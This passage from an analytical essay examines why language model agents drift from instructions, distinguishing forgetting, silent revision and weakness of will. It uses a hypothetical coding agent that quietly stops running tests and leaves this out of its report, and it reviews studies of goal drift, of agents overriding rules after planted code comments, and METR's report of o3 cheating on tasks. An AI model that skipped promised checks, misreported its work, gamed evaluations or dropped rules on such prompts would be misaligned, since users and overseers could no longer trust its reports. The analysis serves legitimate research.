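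The effect depended on the setting. In a second task, the agent managed an emergency room queue and had instructions to put insured patients first. There, most models recovered from GPT-4o-mini's mistakes, perhaps because sorting a queue leaves less room for error than managing a portfolio.

An agent that inherits drift might be imitating the record or drawing a conclusion from it. A new portfolio manager who found 30 quarters of green investments, and letters praising the fund for them, could reasonably suspect that the mandate had changed and nobody had updated the written version. This would be a change of mind based on misleading evidence. An agent that merely continued the pattern would not have considered the mandate, so it would in effect have forgotten it.

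The published transcripts fit either account. After taking over, Qwen3-235B described a stock as "reinforcing our commitment to sustainability". This could express a conclusion about the fund's policy, but GPT-4o-mini's record was full of similar language, and Qwen3-235B could have copied the reasons along with the actions.

In another experiment, Menon and colleagues gave each model a system prompt that set profit as the goal, followed immediately by a user message telling it to minimise emissions instead. Qwen kept to the system prompt more often than any other model except the two from the GPT-5 family. If Qwen had adopted the earlier drift because it thought the people in charge wanted a new goal, an explicit request for a new goal should have moved it at least as much. It didn't, which is some evidence that Qwen was imitating the earlier behaviour, although a single instruction at the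 start of a run differs in many ways from 30 steps of accumulated history. The same argument does not apply to the Gemini models, because they mostly followed the user's message.

The researchers let Claude Sonnet 4.5 pursue profits for 15 steps and then, without announcing the change, rewrote its system prompt to specify low emissions. The standard version consistently kept pursuing profits. In the published transcript, it ranks the stocks by growth and doesn't mention emissions. The version that reasons first usually switched, and in one run it wrote that it had been doing the opposite of its mandate. Both versions had equal access to the new instruction. The researchers acknowledge that the standard version could have decided to disregard it, but its failure to mention emissions suggests that it didn't consult the instruction.

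A direct test would add a note to GPT-4o-mini's record saying that the previous manager had ignored the mandate and been replaced. All the examples of green investment would remain, but they would no longer be evidence of a new policy. If the drift mostly disappeared, the agents had probably been inferring a new policy from the record, and if it persisted, they had probably been imitating the record. Because the note would also remind the agents of the mandate, a second group should receive a reminder with no explanation of the record.

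### Whether breakdowns follow a filling context

Evidence is mixed on whether agents depart from instructions late in a task because their context is too full, as engineers often suggest. In Gamage's trials, the number of tokens in the context predicted failures, and the number of turns added nothing once tokens were taken into account. But the longest contexts were only about 35,000 tokens, in models with windows of 128,000 to a million tokens. The agents therefore broke rules when their windows were at most about a quarter full, long before compaction would normally begin.

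In Zhu and Yuan's test, models gave satisfactory answers that followed the rule 90.9% of the time at turn 3 and 90.0% at turn 12, so the extra turns made almost no difference on average over that short range. The exception was Gemini-3.1-Pro, which dropped 10 percentage points. Menon and colleagues generally found more drift after a 32-step first phase than after a 16-step one, but the longer phase also left twice as many examples in the record of the agent pursuing the other goal. The repeated-token test by Arike and colleagues comes closest to filling the context without changing anything else, and it produced little drift.

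*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) distinguishes how many steps a task needs, how much text a model can attend to at once, and whether information persists from one step to the next. A long task can run in a short context if the software keeps discarding old material. So an engineer who learns that the coding agent stopped testing after 17 modules has learned little about how full its context was. The agent could have forgotten the rule even if the window was nearly empty.

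### A goal attached to the wrong object

An instruction can also continue to guide an agent but lead to the wrong action. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (Arjmandi, 2026) distinguishes two failures that a single measure of drift would combine. In commitment drift, the intention is absent from the agent's later contexts. In binding drift, the intention and the thing it concerns are both present, but the agent connects them incorrectly. The coding agent would show binding drift if it finished module 18 and ran the full test suite on an old copy of the program. It would not have forgotten the rule, because the rule is the reason it ran any tests.

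Arjmandi tried to separate the two failures in an agent that played puzzle games from the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. Ordinary software stored the agent's plan outside the model and supplied it when the agent chose its next action. In some runs, Arjmandi removed this store. The software still worked out the plan that the complete system would have adopted, but the agent could not see it. Without the store, the rate at which the agent abandoned the plan rose from 0 to 1, the maximum, while binding errors stayed at 0.

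This is very thin evidence about agents that drift from their plans. The comparison comes from one game, with three runs per condition, and Arjmandi could calculate the abandonment score for only two of the three runs without the store. No agent completed a level in any of the study's 52 runs. More seriously, the agent without the store never saw the plan against which Arjmandi scored it, so it could not have forgotten that plan or given it up. The result shows only that the agent's actions did not match a plan it had never seen.

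Binding drift never occurred, because the software checked which object each action had reached. The distinction between the two failures is still useful for diagnosis, because repeating the testing rule would not help a coding agent that already remembers it but is testing the wrong copy.

### The boundary with akrasia

An agent can quote a rule while breaking it, and this alone does not show that it is acting against its better judgement. Kruthof (2026), in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, calls this pattern "knows but violates". Seven models wrote research proposals under fixed constraints while a user pressed them to make the work more novel or add another component. In separate forks of the conversation, the models restated the constraints almost perfectly. Yet their final proposals departed from the constraints in 7.9% to 93.4% of runs, depending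 on the model, when Claude Opus 4.6 was the judge, and in 42.1% to 98.7% when the judge was GPT-5.4, which was stricter.

Opus classed most of these departures as stretching a constraint rather than breaking it. Human raters, who did not know the model or condition behind each proposal, found outright violations in 7.7% of single-turn proposals and 36.6% of those written under pressure.

Kruthof doesn't claim to know the mechanism, and any of the three explanations could produce this result. A model might have added the new component without consulting the budget limit, which would be forgetting. It might have decided that the user's latest request took priority over the original brief, which would be revision. Or it might have judged that it should respect the limit and exceeded it anyway, which would be weakness of will. Because the brief was in the context throughout, the restatement shows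 only that the model could copy out the constraints on request.

The coding agent may have forgotten its promise in effect even if it can quote it exactly after module 40. Similarly, a woman who walks past the postbox with a letter she meant to post could have said what she meant to do with it if asked, and nobody would call her weak-willed. If a rule played no part in an agent's choice, the agent had in effect forgotten it, and quoting the rule later isn't evidence that it hadn't.

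An agent that never considered the tests can count as having forgotten the rule, even though the rule was in front of it and it could have looked. This isn't akrasia, because the agent neither judged that it should run the tests nor intentionally skipped them. But the fact that it could have looked may be a good reason to hold it to a higher standard than an agent whose software deleted the rule.

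Cases are harder to classify when a rule has lost only some of its influence. Mistral still avoided bullet points in a third of its summaries at turn 16. Gamage did not run the same session without the rule, so it is unclear how many of those summaries would have been free of bullet points anyway. If Mistral would otherwise have used them every time, the rule was still having an effect, and it may have had some influence even on the summaries that broke it. That influence would rule out complete forgetting in those summaries, but it would not be enough to make them cases of weakness of will, because a rule can make an action slightly less likely without the agent ever judging that it should obey.

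An agent can also act on one part of a goal but not another. In some of Menon and colleagues' runs, agents that had correctly switched to maximising profits invested all their new money to that end but kept the low-emission stocks they already owned. They were clearly acting on the goal, so they had not forgotten it as a whole, but they might have neglected or misunderstood the requirement to sell. In one transcript, Qwen3-235B identified two such stocks as prime candidates for sale, then kept them because it had received no explicit order to sell. It had considered the sale, which rules out forgetting, and its stated reason makes this look more like a misreading of its instructions than weakness of will.

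For the coding agent, evidence against forgetting has to come from its work on module 18. If it wrote "I should run the suite now" and then opened module 19 without running it, it had probably considered the rule, and the remaining question is why it didn't follow it. If the log shows nothing between the last edit in module 18 and the first in module 19, the agent may still have forgotten the rule at that point, even if it can recite its promise perfectly afterwards.

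The agent's silence about the skipped tests in its closing report needs a separate explanation. Unlike an agent whose software has deleted the promise, this one could still have checked its work against it, and writing a report on the migration was an obvious occasion to do so. If forgetting is the whole explanation, the promise had no influence at module 18, at the 22 modules that followed, or when the agent described its work to the user. Imitation makes the run of skipped tests less surprising, since each one set a precedent for the next. It explains the report less well, because the report was a new kind of task with no earlier example to copy.

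## Changing one's mind without reporting it

A coding agent that changes its mind at module 18 skips the tests on purpose, and it may be right to do so. The user still has reason to complain, because the agent never told her it had stopped testing.

### What a revision requires

In a genuine revision, the agent considers the old plan, finds something that counts against it, replaces it with a new one, and then takes steps that fit the new plan.

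Suppose the coding agent decides at module 18 that the slow suite adds nothing beyond compiling each module, and the log then contains a compile command after every module from 18 to 40. This would be a clear case of revision.

The diagnosis may change if one of the parts is missing. An agent that compiled module 18 out of routine, without considering the suite, has forgotten its promise. An agent that decided to compile every module and then compiled none of them may have forgotten the new plan as well, or may never have seriously adopted it. An agent that skipped module 18 because only its comments had changed, then resumed testing at module 19, has made an exception to its plan without replacing it.

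An agent can change its mind for a bad reason. Compiling can catch a missing name but not a function that returns the wrong value. Seventeen clean runs don't show that the test suite is useless, since the first 17 modules may have been the easy ones. An agent that overlooks these points has still revised its plan, even if it gave up its resolution too readily.

### When an agent may drop an intention

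Computer scientists have tried to define the conditions under which an artificial planner may give up a goal. Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), used such conditions to specify how an agent is committed to its goals. Their main concept is the persistent goal, which Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, define in a slightly different version. An agent has a persistent goal *p*, held for a reason *q*, if:

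- it believes that *p* is not yet true;
- it wants *p* to be true at some point;
- it will continue to want this until it believes that *p* is true, that *p* will never be true, or that *q* is false.

A persistent goal need not include a reason *q*. Levesque and colleagues call an agent whose goal lacks one "fanatically" committed, because it can drop the goal only once the goal is achieved or impossible. They define an intention to act as a persistent goal of having done the action while believing throughout that one was doing it. A coding agent that ran the full test suite by accident would therefore not have carried out its intention to run it.

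Suppose the agent's goal is to run the suite on module 18 before starting work on module 19. If the agent is fanatically committed, it can't drop this goal just because the suite is slow. But if it adopted the goal because the suite catches faults that compiling misses, it may drop the goal once it believes that compiling catches them all. So whether it was permitted to change its mind depends on why it adopted the plan, and "I will run the full test suite after every module" doesn't include a reason.

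These conditions depend on what the agent believes, so they also permit a revision based on a careless belief. They can even allow an agent to drop a goal it has just violated. Once the agent starts module 19, the suite can no longer run before module 19, so the agent may drop the goal as impossible. An investigator therefore has to ask what the agent believed just before it started module 19.

Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, compare three strategies of commitment. BDI stands for belief, desire and intention.

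| Strategy | The agent keeps its intention until | What would end the testing early |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | it believes it has succeeded | Nothing, even if the suite no longer runs |
| Single-minded | it believes it has succeeded, or no longer believes success is possible | A suite that cannot run |
| Open-minded | it believes it has succeeded, or no longer has the goal | A decision that the tests are not worth running |

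Only the open-minded agent could stop testing because it thought the tests had become pointless. The strategy doesn't specify what should lead an agent to change its goals, so it permits bad revisions as well as good ones. Rao and Georgeff also describe a mixed strategy, in which an agent is open-minded about its ends but single-minded about its means. A coding agent of this kind could abandon the migration, but while it continued, it wouldn't replace testing with compiling.

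None of these strategies protects an agent against forgetting. Rao and Georgeff prove that a single-minded agent will eventually believe it has achieved what it intends if it acts only intentionally and preserves its beliefs about the goal from one action to the next. Compaction can violate the second condition by dropping those beliefs.

Language model agents' task lists usually contain much less than these definitions require. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026) points out that a task field doesn't count as a commitment in this sense unless the software records why the commitment is still active and what would allow the agent to abandon it. For the migration, the entry could read, "Run the full suite after every module, because compiling misses changes in behaviour. Stop only if the suite cannot run or the user agrees." An engineer who found that the tests had stopped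 could then check whether either condition held.

### How often to reconsider

An agent that reconsiders its plan at every step wastes effort, and one that never does may persist with a plan that no longer makes sense. Ideally, an agent would reconsider only when that would lead it to drop an intention, but it usually can't know this in advance.

Kinny and Georgeff (1991) simulated "bold" agents, which never reconsidered their plans, and "cautious" agents, which reconsidered before every step. According to *An Architectural Approach to Ensuring Consistency in Hierarchical Execution* (2011), the bold agents performed better when the environment was fairly static. Their advantage should shrink in a faster-changing environment, where a bold agent is more likely to continue with an outdated plan. The 2011 paper describes an architecture that makes agents more cautious by tracking which facts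 their current reasoning depends on, and reports results "somewhat consistent" with the earlier ones.

A migration is a fairly static environment, since the agent itself makes most of the changes to the program. This suggests that the coding agent should normally run its tests without asking each time whether they are worthwhile. But the agent's software queries the model again at every step, and unless the software enforces the plan, the model can reconsider the tests each time. A designer can set a BDI agent to carry out its plan without reconsidering, but a language model agent may have no such setting.

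### The duty to tell a partner

Even a good revision can leave other people worse off if they don't know about it. Levesque and colleagues give the example of a convoy in which driver A has agreed to lead driver B until B knows the way home. They argue that it isn't enough for each driver to intend to do his own part. A can realise that he doesn't know where B lives, give up, and speed away without telling B. The convoy can also fail when neither driver has given up, because B might see A make an unexpected turn, conclude that A is lost, and make other plans.

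Their solution is a joint persistent goal, which binds both partners until they mutually believe that the goal is achieved, that it is impossible, or that the reason for it no longer holds. Partners mutually believe something when both believe it, each believes that the other believes it, and so on. A partner who privately discovers that the goal is achieved or impossible stops pursuing it but must make this mutually known, which usually requires telling the other partner.

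The rule is stricter for a partner who thinks the goal is still possible but no longer worthwhile. Under the paper's definition, he has to continue until both partners believe that the reason for the goal has gone. The coding agent would have to keep testing until the user agreed to stop. That may be too strict if the user is asleep and the suite is expensive, so a designer might reasonably require only prompt notice. But even if the agent was right that the suite was useless, it could still be at fault for stopping without telling anyone.

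This duty applies only if the testing was a joint commitment. It plausibly was if the user asked for the tests, or if she read the agent's promise and both understood that she was relying on it. If the agent wrote the promise in a notes file she never opened, they had no mutual belief about testing and so no joint commitment to it. The migration itself could still be a joint goal. Levesque and colleagues observe that a party to a contract must be prepared to show that it did what it agreed to do. A closing report that lists 40 modules without explaining how the agent checked them gives the user little evidence that they work.

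Joint commitment also explains why silence misleads. In a working convoy, A assumes B is still following unless B signals otherwise. Similarly, a user who hears of no change will assume the agent is still running the tests.

The theory assumes that partners can always communicate. Levesque and colleagues acknowledge that it also provides no way to avoid deception or recognise true commitment. The theory can explain why the coding agent should have reported the change, but not why it didn't.

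### Why an agent might not report a change

The agent may have had no good occasion to report the change. In Codex, a message without a tool call ends the turn, so an agent that stopped at module 18 to consult the user would also stop the migration. The user may have asked for a closing report that only listed modules. But if she didn't specify what it should contain, the agent could have mentioned the change there.

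The agent may also have considered the switch from testing to compiling a minor technical choice, not worth mentioning in a closing report that has to omit most of what happened over 40 modules. It would then have misjudged what the user cared about without trying to hide anything. An instruction to report every departure from an announced plan would probably fix this.

Compaction could also remove the reason before the agent writes its report. Suppose the agent switches from testing to compiling at module 18, and the software compacts its context at module 30. The summary might contain only "compile each module after migrating it". When the agent writes its closing report, it is faithfully following its current plan and may not know that it ever had another. It would then have stopped testing because it changed its mind, and failed to report the change because it had forgotten it.

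The agent may even have been unable to state its reason when it made the change. In Agolli's terms, a real consideration against testing may have influenced its choice without being available to its self-assessment. The agent could still report that it had stopped testing, as long as its context included the record of its commands.

Finally, the agent may be concealing the change. It would have to know that the tests had stopped, expect the user to object, and leave the change out of its report so that she wouldn't find out. An incomplete report is weak evidence of concealment, because the other causes can produce one too. Even the false statement "I tested all 40 modules" could be an honest mistake if compaction had removed the record of the change. An agent could also conceal a departure whatever originally caused it. For example, it could forget the tests at module 18, notice the gap at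 module 40, and hide it.

### Which instructions agents override

In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents give up a rule more readily when it conflicts with a value they seem to hold. They gave GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 12 programming requests in random order. The system prompt contained a rule that favoured one of two competing values. In some runs, the code included comments in favour of the other value, ranging from a colleague's casual tip to a notice that auditors had found a critical privacy problem.

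The rules concerned whether to anonymise user records, whether to write test passwords into the code, and whether to check a user's login again before each sensitive operation. The researchers tested each rule and its opposite, with and without hostile comments, ten times per model. The table summarises the results with hostile comments.

| The rule favoured | The comments favoured | What happened |
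|---|---|---|
| Usefulness of data | Privacy | GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5 often broke the rule |
| Privacy | Usefulness of data | Grok Code Fast 1 often broke the rule |
| Convenience | Security | GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5 broke the rule increasingly often |
| Security | Convenience | Few violations |
| Efficiency | Security | GPT-5 mini broke the rule in every run by the ninth request |
| Security | Efficiency | Few violations |

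GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5 mostly departed from their instructions when doing so favored privacy or security. Saebo and colleagues conclude that the models hold some values more strongly than others, and that people with access to the code could exploit this. For example, an attacker could invent a security concern to make an agent disregard a legitimate instruction.

GPT-5 mini's behaviour under the efficiency rule looks most like a change of mind. A second model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged whether each violation was clearly intentional. It found no intentional violations at the first request but found them in every run by the ninth, so GPT-5 mini seems to have followed the rule before abandoning it. In contrast, Grok violated a rule at every step of one run. Nothing suggests that Grok had adopted the rule in that run, so it may have had no plan to revise.

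Some of the other violations may not have been decisions. When there were no hostile comments, GPT-5 mini and Grok increasingly failed to include the passwords that the convenience rule required, but the judge did not find corresponding evidence of intent. Saebo and colleagues suggest that these may have been failures of capability. An agent could break this rule just by leaving out a password, so an agent that never considered the rule would get the same score as one that deliberately rejected it.

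The privacy rules are a better test because the agent had to choose explicitly whether to anonymise the records. When the rule required raw data, GPT-5 mini almost never broke it without comments but almost always did with them. Forgetting can't easily explain this difference unless the comments distracted the model from the rule.

The judge's verdicts on intent are less reliable. It received the rule, the original file and the agent's changes, so it mostly had to infer intent from the finished work. Because the judge was inconsistent at identifying intentional drift, the researchers relied mainly on a program that searched the code for specific patterns.

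Agents in the study also sometimes disclosed what they were doing. When Grok broke the privacy rule, it told the user that its code "exports full-fidelity user records to the pipeline without anonymization". Whatever its reason for overriding the rule, Grok announced the departure. The study does not report how often agents disclosed their violations, so it offers little evidence about how common silent revision is.

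### How contrary advice changes an answer

Other evidence comes from a simpler task in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked models to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. They then gave the model advice from a fictitious second model, along with that adviser's supposed accuracy, and asked for a final answer. They sometimes let the model see its first answer and sometimes replaced it with "xx".

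The researchers measured the model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the two options, without asking it to state its confidence. They could therefore hide the first answer from the model and still know how confident it had been. Most of their analysis concerns Gemma 3 12B, a small open-weight model from Google, which answered 2,000 questions under each of 36 conditions.

When advice contradicted its first answer, Gemma switched 85.0% of the time if that answer was hidden and 39.2% if it was visible. It never switched when the answer was visible and it received no contrary advice. Seeing its earlier choice made the model more confident in it, even when it had learned nothing new. The researchers call this a choice-supportive bias.

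To test whether Gemma was just copying its visible answer, the researchers asked it which of two numbers was even, a task it could do perfectly. When they replaced its correct first answer with a wrong one, it changed the answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when they showed its real answer. It was therefore taking the question into account as well as the earlier answer.

Across all conditions, Gemma was less likely to switch its answer when it had been more confident at first. When its first answer was hidden and an adviser said to be 60% accurate disagreed with it, Gemma switched more than half the time if its initial confidence was below 0.92, and less often above that. The threshold rose to 0.96 with an adviser said to be 70% accurate, so Gemma gave more weight to a better adviser, as a reasonable person would.

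Gemma gave contrary advice too much weight. When its first answer was hidden, contrary advice moved its confidence 2.58 times as far, on average, as it would have moved an ideal Bayesian reasoner's, while supporting advice moved it only 1.095 times as far. When the first answer was visible, contrary advice still had about twice the appropriate effect, after the researchers corrected for the confidence Gemma gained from seeing that answer.

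A coding agent might similarly keep a plan that stays visible in its context, and more readily replace one that compaction removes. This is a conjecture, because Kumaran and colleagues studied answers to factual questions, and an agent can give up a plan without changing its mind about any fact.

### Why sensitivity does not prove reconsideration

A model can respond to advice or to a competing value without reconsidering anything. When Kumaran and colleagues hid Gemma's first answer, the model could think about the question again, but it couldn't weigh that answer against the advice. They count any difference between the first and final answers as a change of mind, which is reasonable for their purposes but broader than revision. The 39.2% figure, from when the first answer was visible, is more relevant to revision than the 85.0% figure, because the model could have considered and rejected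 its earlier answer only if it could see it.

Gemma also sometimes changed a hidden answer when it received no advice. The researchers attribute these changes to random variation in the model's output and small differences in wording. The changes were more common when Gemma's initial confidence was low, presumably because a nearly undecided model can easily give a different answer on a second attempt. So the link between low confidence and changed answers doesn't show that the model reconsidered.

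Gemma also changed its answer in response to advice that gave it no reason to. On a question with two options, an adviser with 50% accuracy is no better than a coin toss, and the prompt included this information. Gemma still switched more than half the time when such an adviser disagreed with it, if Gemma's own answer was hidden and its initial confidence was below 0.77.

The study by Saebo and colleagues has a similar ambiguity. Some comments in the code gave reasons, but others were orders, such as a notice that anonymisation was mandatory with immediate effect. GPT-5 mini might have weighed the privacy risk and changed its policy. It might also have followed the most recent order without comparing it with the original rule, or fallen back on secure programming habits learned in training. After breaking a rule several times, it could also have been copying its own recent work. The researchers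 acknowledge that their causal analysis is too limited to identify the causes of drift confidently.

Sensitivity to a value also does not distinguish revision from weakness of will. GPT-5 mini may have concluded that the efficiency rule was wrong, or it may have still endorsed the rule but broken it because of a strong inclination towards security. In both cases, it would break the rule more often when the comments appealed to security.

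The same problem arises if the coding agent runs fewer tests as the suite gets slower. This would show that the time tests take affects what the agent does. The agent has revised its plan only if it considered that time, decided against the tests and adopted another plan. A slow suite could also make an agent more tempted to skip a test that it still thought it should run.

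## Acting against a resolution one still endorses

If the coding agent was akratic, it skipped the test at module 18 while judging that it should run the test. Philosophers have long doubted that anyone can act this way, and their doubts help with diagnosis by suggesting other explanations for apparent akrasia.

### Davidson's conditions and his puzzle

In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates claims that nobody continues with one course of action while believing that a better one is available. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) begins the modern debate with R. M. Hare, who reached a similar conclusion in 1952. Hare held that sincerely judging "I ought to do this now" involves accepting a command to oneself, and that anyone who accepts such a command will obey it if they can. So a person who seems to act against their judgement either can't do otherwise or doesn't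 really hold the judgement. In the second case, they may be using "ought" in what Hare called an "inverted-commas" sense, to report what other people would say they ought to do.

These two descriptions don't seem to cover every case. The philosopher J. L. Austin imagined being tempted by a second portion of ice cream at a college dinner and taking it calmly, without losing control.

Donald Davidson tried in 1970 to show how akrasia is possible. On his definition, an agent acts akratically in doing *b* if and only if:

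- it does *b* intentionally;
- it believes that another action, *a*, is open to it;
- it judges that, all things considered, it would be better to do *a* than *b*.

For the coding agent, *a* is running the suite on module 18 and *b* is moving on without running it. An agent that believes the suite is broken does not meet the second condition. Whether an agent meets the first depends on how the action is described, as the notes to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explain. An agent that has forgotten the tests intentionally opens module 19 but does not intentionally skip a test.

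The puzzle is that two plausible principles seem to make akrasia impossible:

- If an agent wants to do *a* more than *b*, and believes itself free to do either, then it will intentionally do *a* if it intentionally does either.
- If an agent judges that it would be better to do *a* than *b*, then it wants to do *a* more than *b*.

Together, these imply that an agent that judges testing to be better, and believes it is free to test, will never intentionally move on instead.

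Davidson's solution is to distinguish two judgements. "In light of everything I know, testing looks better than moving on" relates a conclusion to a set of reasons, while "Testing is better than moving on" states the conclusion outright. A detective can similarly accept that all his evidence points to Colonel Mustard without yet concluding that Mustard is guilty. Davidson's principles concern the outright judgement, but his definition of akrasia requires only the judgement relative to reasons. An akratic agent can therefore judge that testing is better in light of everything it knows without concluding outright that testing is better. It doesn't contradict itself, but it is irrational because it violates the principle that agents should perform the action they judge best on all the available reasons.

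Most later philosophers think this leaves out real cases. Bratman describes Sam, who is deep into a bottle of wine although he needs a clear head in the morning. When a friend asks how he can think it best to drink, Sam replies that he thinks it would be best to abstain, but he is drinking anyway. Sam seems to have reached a conclusion about what is best and to be acting against it.

Alfred Mele rejects the assumption that desire always follows judgement. He argues that the strength of a desire does not always match how highly the agent values its object, for example because the reward is close. In the migration, the next finished module is always close, while the benefit of a test run may not appear until much later.

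This makes akrasia easier to explain but harder to distinguish from compulsion. If the coding agent's tendency to finish the list would have moved it on to module 19 regardless of its judgment, it is unclear whether it skipped the test freely. Its 17 earlier test runs show that it could generally run the suite, but not that it could have done so at module 18.

### Holton's alternative

Holton thinks philosophers have been wrong to equate weakness of will with akrasia. In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, he imagines a man who is convinced he should give up meat but goes on eating it. If the man cheerfully admits the inconsistency and has never intended to stop, he is akratic, but Holton would not call him weak-willed. Holton would call him weak-willed if he kept vowing to stop and kept giving in.

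For Holton, weakness of will is the unreasonable revision of a resolution in response to the inclinations that the person formed it to defeat. The revision has to be unreasonable because some resolutions are not worth keeping. Someone who resolves to go without water for two days, just to see what it feels like, would be stubborn to persist once they became extremely thirsty. A person is also not weak-willed if they give up a resolution because they came to believe it rested on a false premise, even if that belief is unreasonable, unless the temptation produced the belief.

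Suppose the coding agent had resolved to run the test suite even when it became slow. If it then stopped testing because the suite had become slow, and that was not a good reason to stop, it would be weak-willed by Holton's definition. It would only be mistaken if it had misread a manual and stopped because it thought that compiling included the tests.

An agent that revises a resolution too readily has still changed its mind. Saying that it did so too readily criticizes its reasons for reconsidering, but adds nothing about how it came to skip the test. So if an investigator establishes that the agent had stopped endorsing the tests, that rules out akrasia, even if the agent gave in to exactly the temptation it had resolved to resist.

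An agent can even be akratic because it keeps a resolution. Yao's *Strong-willed Akrasia* discusses the possibility of being strong-willed in acting against one's best judgement. The coding agent might have resolved to finish the migration that night even if it later had doubts. If it judged at module 18 that it should stop and test, but kept going because of its resolution, it would be acting against its judgement without lacking resolve.

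### What people call weakness of will

Holton originally claimed that his account captured what ordinary people mean by "weakness of will". Mele replied that the ordinary notion covers acting against a judgement as well as against a resolution, and supported this with surveys. *What in the world is weakness of will?* (May and Holton, 2010) describes and criticises those surveys.

When Mele asked students to define "weakness of will", 11 of them (about 15%) mentioned doing something one knew or believed one should not do. Only one mentioned doing something one had decided or resolved not to do. When he offered another group both definitions, 49% chose the one based on belief, 33% chose the one based on decision, and 18% preferred neither. He then described Joe, a smoker who judges on New Year's Eve that it would be best to quit but never decides to. Most participants (80%) agreed that Joe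 "displays some weakness of will", although he had not broken a resolution to quit.

May and Holton point out that Joe says he will have to psych himself up to make the decision, so some participants may have thought that he had resolved to decide and then broken that resolution. The word "some" also makes the statement easy to accept. When Mele instead asked whether Joe "does not display any weakness of will", only 58% disagreed and 38% agreed, although as many people should have disagreed with this wording as agreed with the original, and vice versa.

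In the first of their own experiments, May and Holton gave each of 97 participants one of four stories, which varied whether a character violated a judgement, a resolution, both or neither. In one, a dieter eats doughnuts although he thought it best to avoid them and had planned to do so. In another, a married Victorian woman has an affair that she planned but considers wrong and unwise.

They conclude from their experiments as a whole that no simple definition of weakness of will is right, including Holton's original one. Violating a judgement and violating a resolution both count towards weakness of will, but neither is sufficient on its own, and whether people call an action weak-willed also depends on its moral character. Mele has since returned to the question in a book, *Backsliding*. According to its review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, much of his argument against Holton there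 rests on his surveys.

These studies are about how people use a phrase, so they can't show why a particular agent dropped its plan. They do suggest that "weak-willed" is a poor diagnosis. An engineer who is told that a coding agent was weak-willed when it skipped a test still needs to find out whether the agent thought at the time that it should run the test.

### When temptation changes the judgement first

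A single lapse can involve both revision and akrasia. Holton compares suspending a resolution under strong temptation to removing the bolts from a sluice gate just to feel the force of the water, and he describes three possible results. The desire may overwhelm the person's judgement, which is akrasia. It may corrupt their judgement, so that they do what now seems best but would not have seemed best when they were calmer. Or it may make them drop the resolution so quickly that they never judge the matter.

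Of these, corrupted judgement may be the most common. Ginet, reviewing Holton's 2009 book *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, reports that people who succumb to ordinary temptation have typically changed their judgement about what is best by the time they act. Holton thinks addiction is different and often involves akrasia as well as weakness of will. If language model agents resemble people facing ordinary temptation, then in many of their apparent failures of will they have already revised their judgement by the time they act.

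Suppose the coding agent writes at module 18, "I should run the suite. But it takes forty minutes and has found nothing. Compiling would catch most faults, so I'll do that from now on." If these sentences express its judgements as it makes them, it endorses testing at the beginning and no longer does by the end. If it opens module 19 only after the last sentence, it has revised its plan, perhaps because the delay corrupted its judgement. If it opens module 19 after the first sentence and writes the rest while working on it, it has acted akratically and then rationalised what it did.

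According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Alison McIntyre thinks it is typically better to break a resolution while still judging that one should keep it (akrasia) than to rationalise the lapse. The akratic person has at least stayed clear-headed about their reasons. She argues that if philosophers treated only akrasia as seriously irrational, people would have a perverse incentive to rationalise their lapses. Her preference seems right for the coding agent too. An agent that still thinks it should have tested module 18 has a reason to go back or tell the user, whereas one that has persuaded itself that compiling is enough may see no need to do either.

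Holton argues that people resist temptation mainly by refusing to reconsider their resolutions, while remaining aware of them. He cites experiments by the psychologist Walter Mischel, in which children could have one cookie immediately or two if they waited. Children who could see the reward for waiting did far worse than those who could not, and Holton thinks this is because seeing it led them to reconsider. If the same is true of agents, a reminder to the coding agent should just state the rule, without inviting it to weigh the pros and cons of testing at every module. But a finding about young children may not apply to language models.

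### o3's verdict on its own plan

The best candidate for akrasia in an AI agent comes from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025) reports that several models tried to get high scores on programming and research tasks by cheating. Most of the examples involve o3, an OpenAI model. After o3 had produced a plan to cheat on one task, METR asked it whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" in 10 out of 10 attempts.

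Telling o3 not to cheat had little effect. METR added different instructions to the prompt for one task and ran the model 20 times with each. The model still planned to cheat in most runs, both when told to solve the task in the intended way and when told not to cheat. It also cheated in 14 of 20 runs when the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real-world consequences, though METR thinks the model could probably tell the scenario was contrived.

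This meets some of Davidson's conditions. The plan was deliberate, and o3 could presumably have attempted the task honestly. But METR asked about the user's intention, not o3's own judgement, and o3 could know that the user objected to cheating without judging it wrong itself. Even if o3 had added that it "ought" not to cheat, it might have been using the word in Hare's inverted-commas sense, to report other people's standards without endorsing them. METR's interpretation is that the models seem misaligned with the user's goals, which is closer to indifference than to weakness of will.

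METR notes that models also say, when asked in general, that they would never cheat. This is closer to endorsing a resolution not to cheat, but it need not apply to the case at hand. METR suggests that a model might see its evaluations as a kind of game in which finding unconventional solutions is part of the challenge. It could then sincerely disapprove of cheating without thinking that it was cheating.

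There is also no evidence in the report that o3 had made a resolution, because nothing shows that it adopted METR's instruction as a plan of its own. o3 may also have effectively forgotten the instruction and not considered the user's wishes until METR questioned it. The reasoning traces that METR examined included plans for how to cheat, so the cheating was no accident, but an agent can plan a strategy carefully without considering a rule against it.

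On some other tasks, o3 reliably said that its cheating matched the user's intention, so some of the cases may have been misunderstandings. METR also found that the agents accurately described what they were doing, both in their reasoning traces and in their output. Even if o3 showed weakness of will, its cheating was not unannounced.

### Giving in to a suggestion

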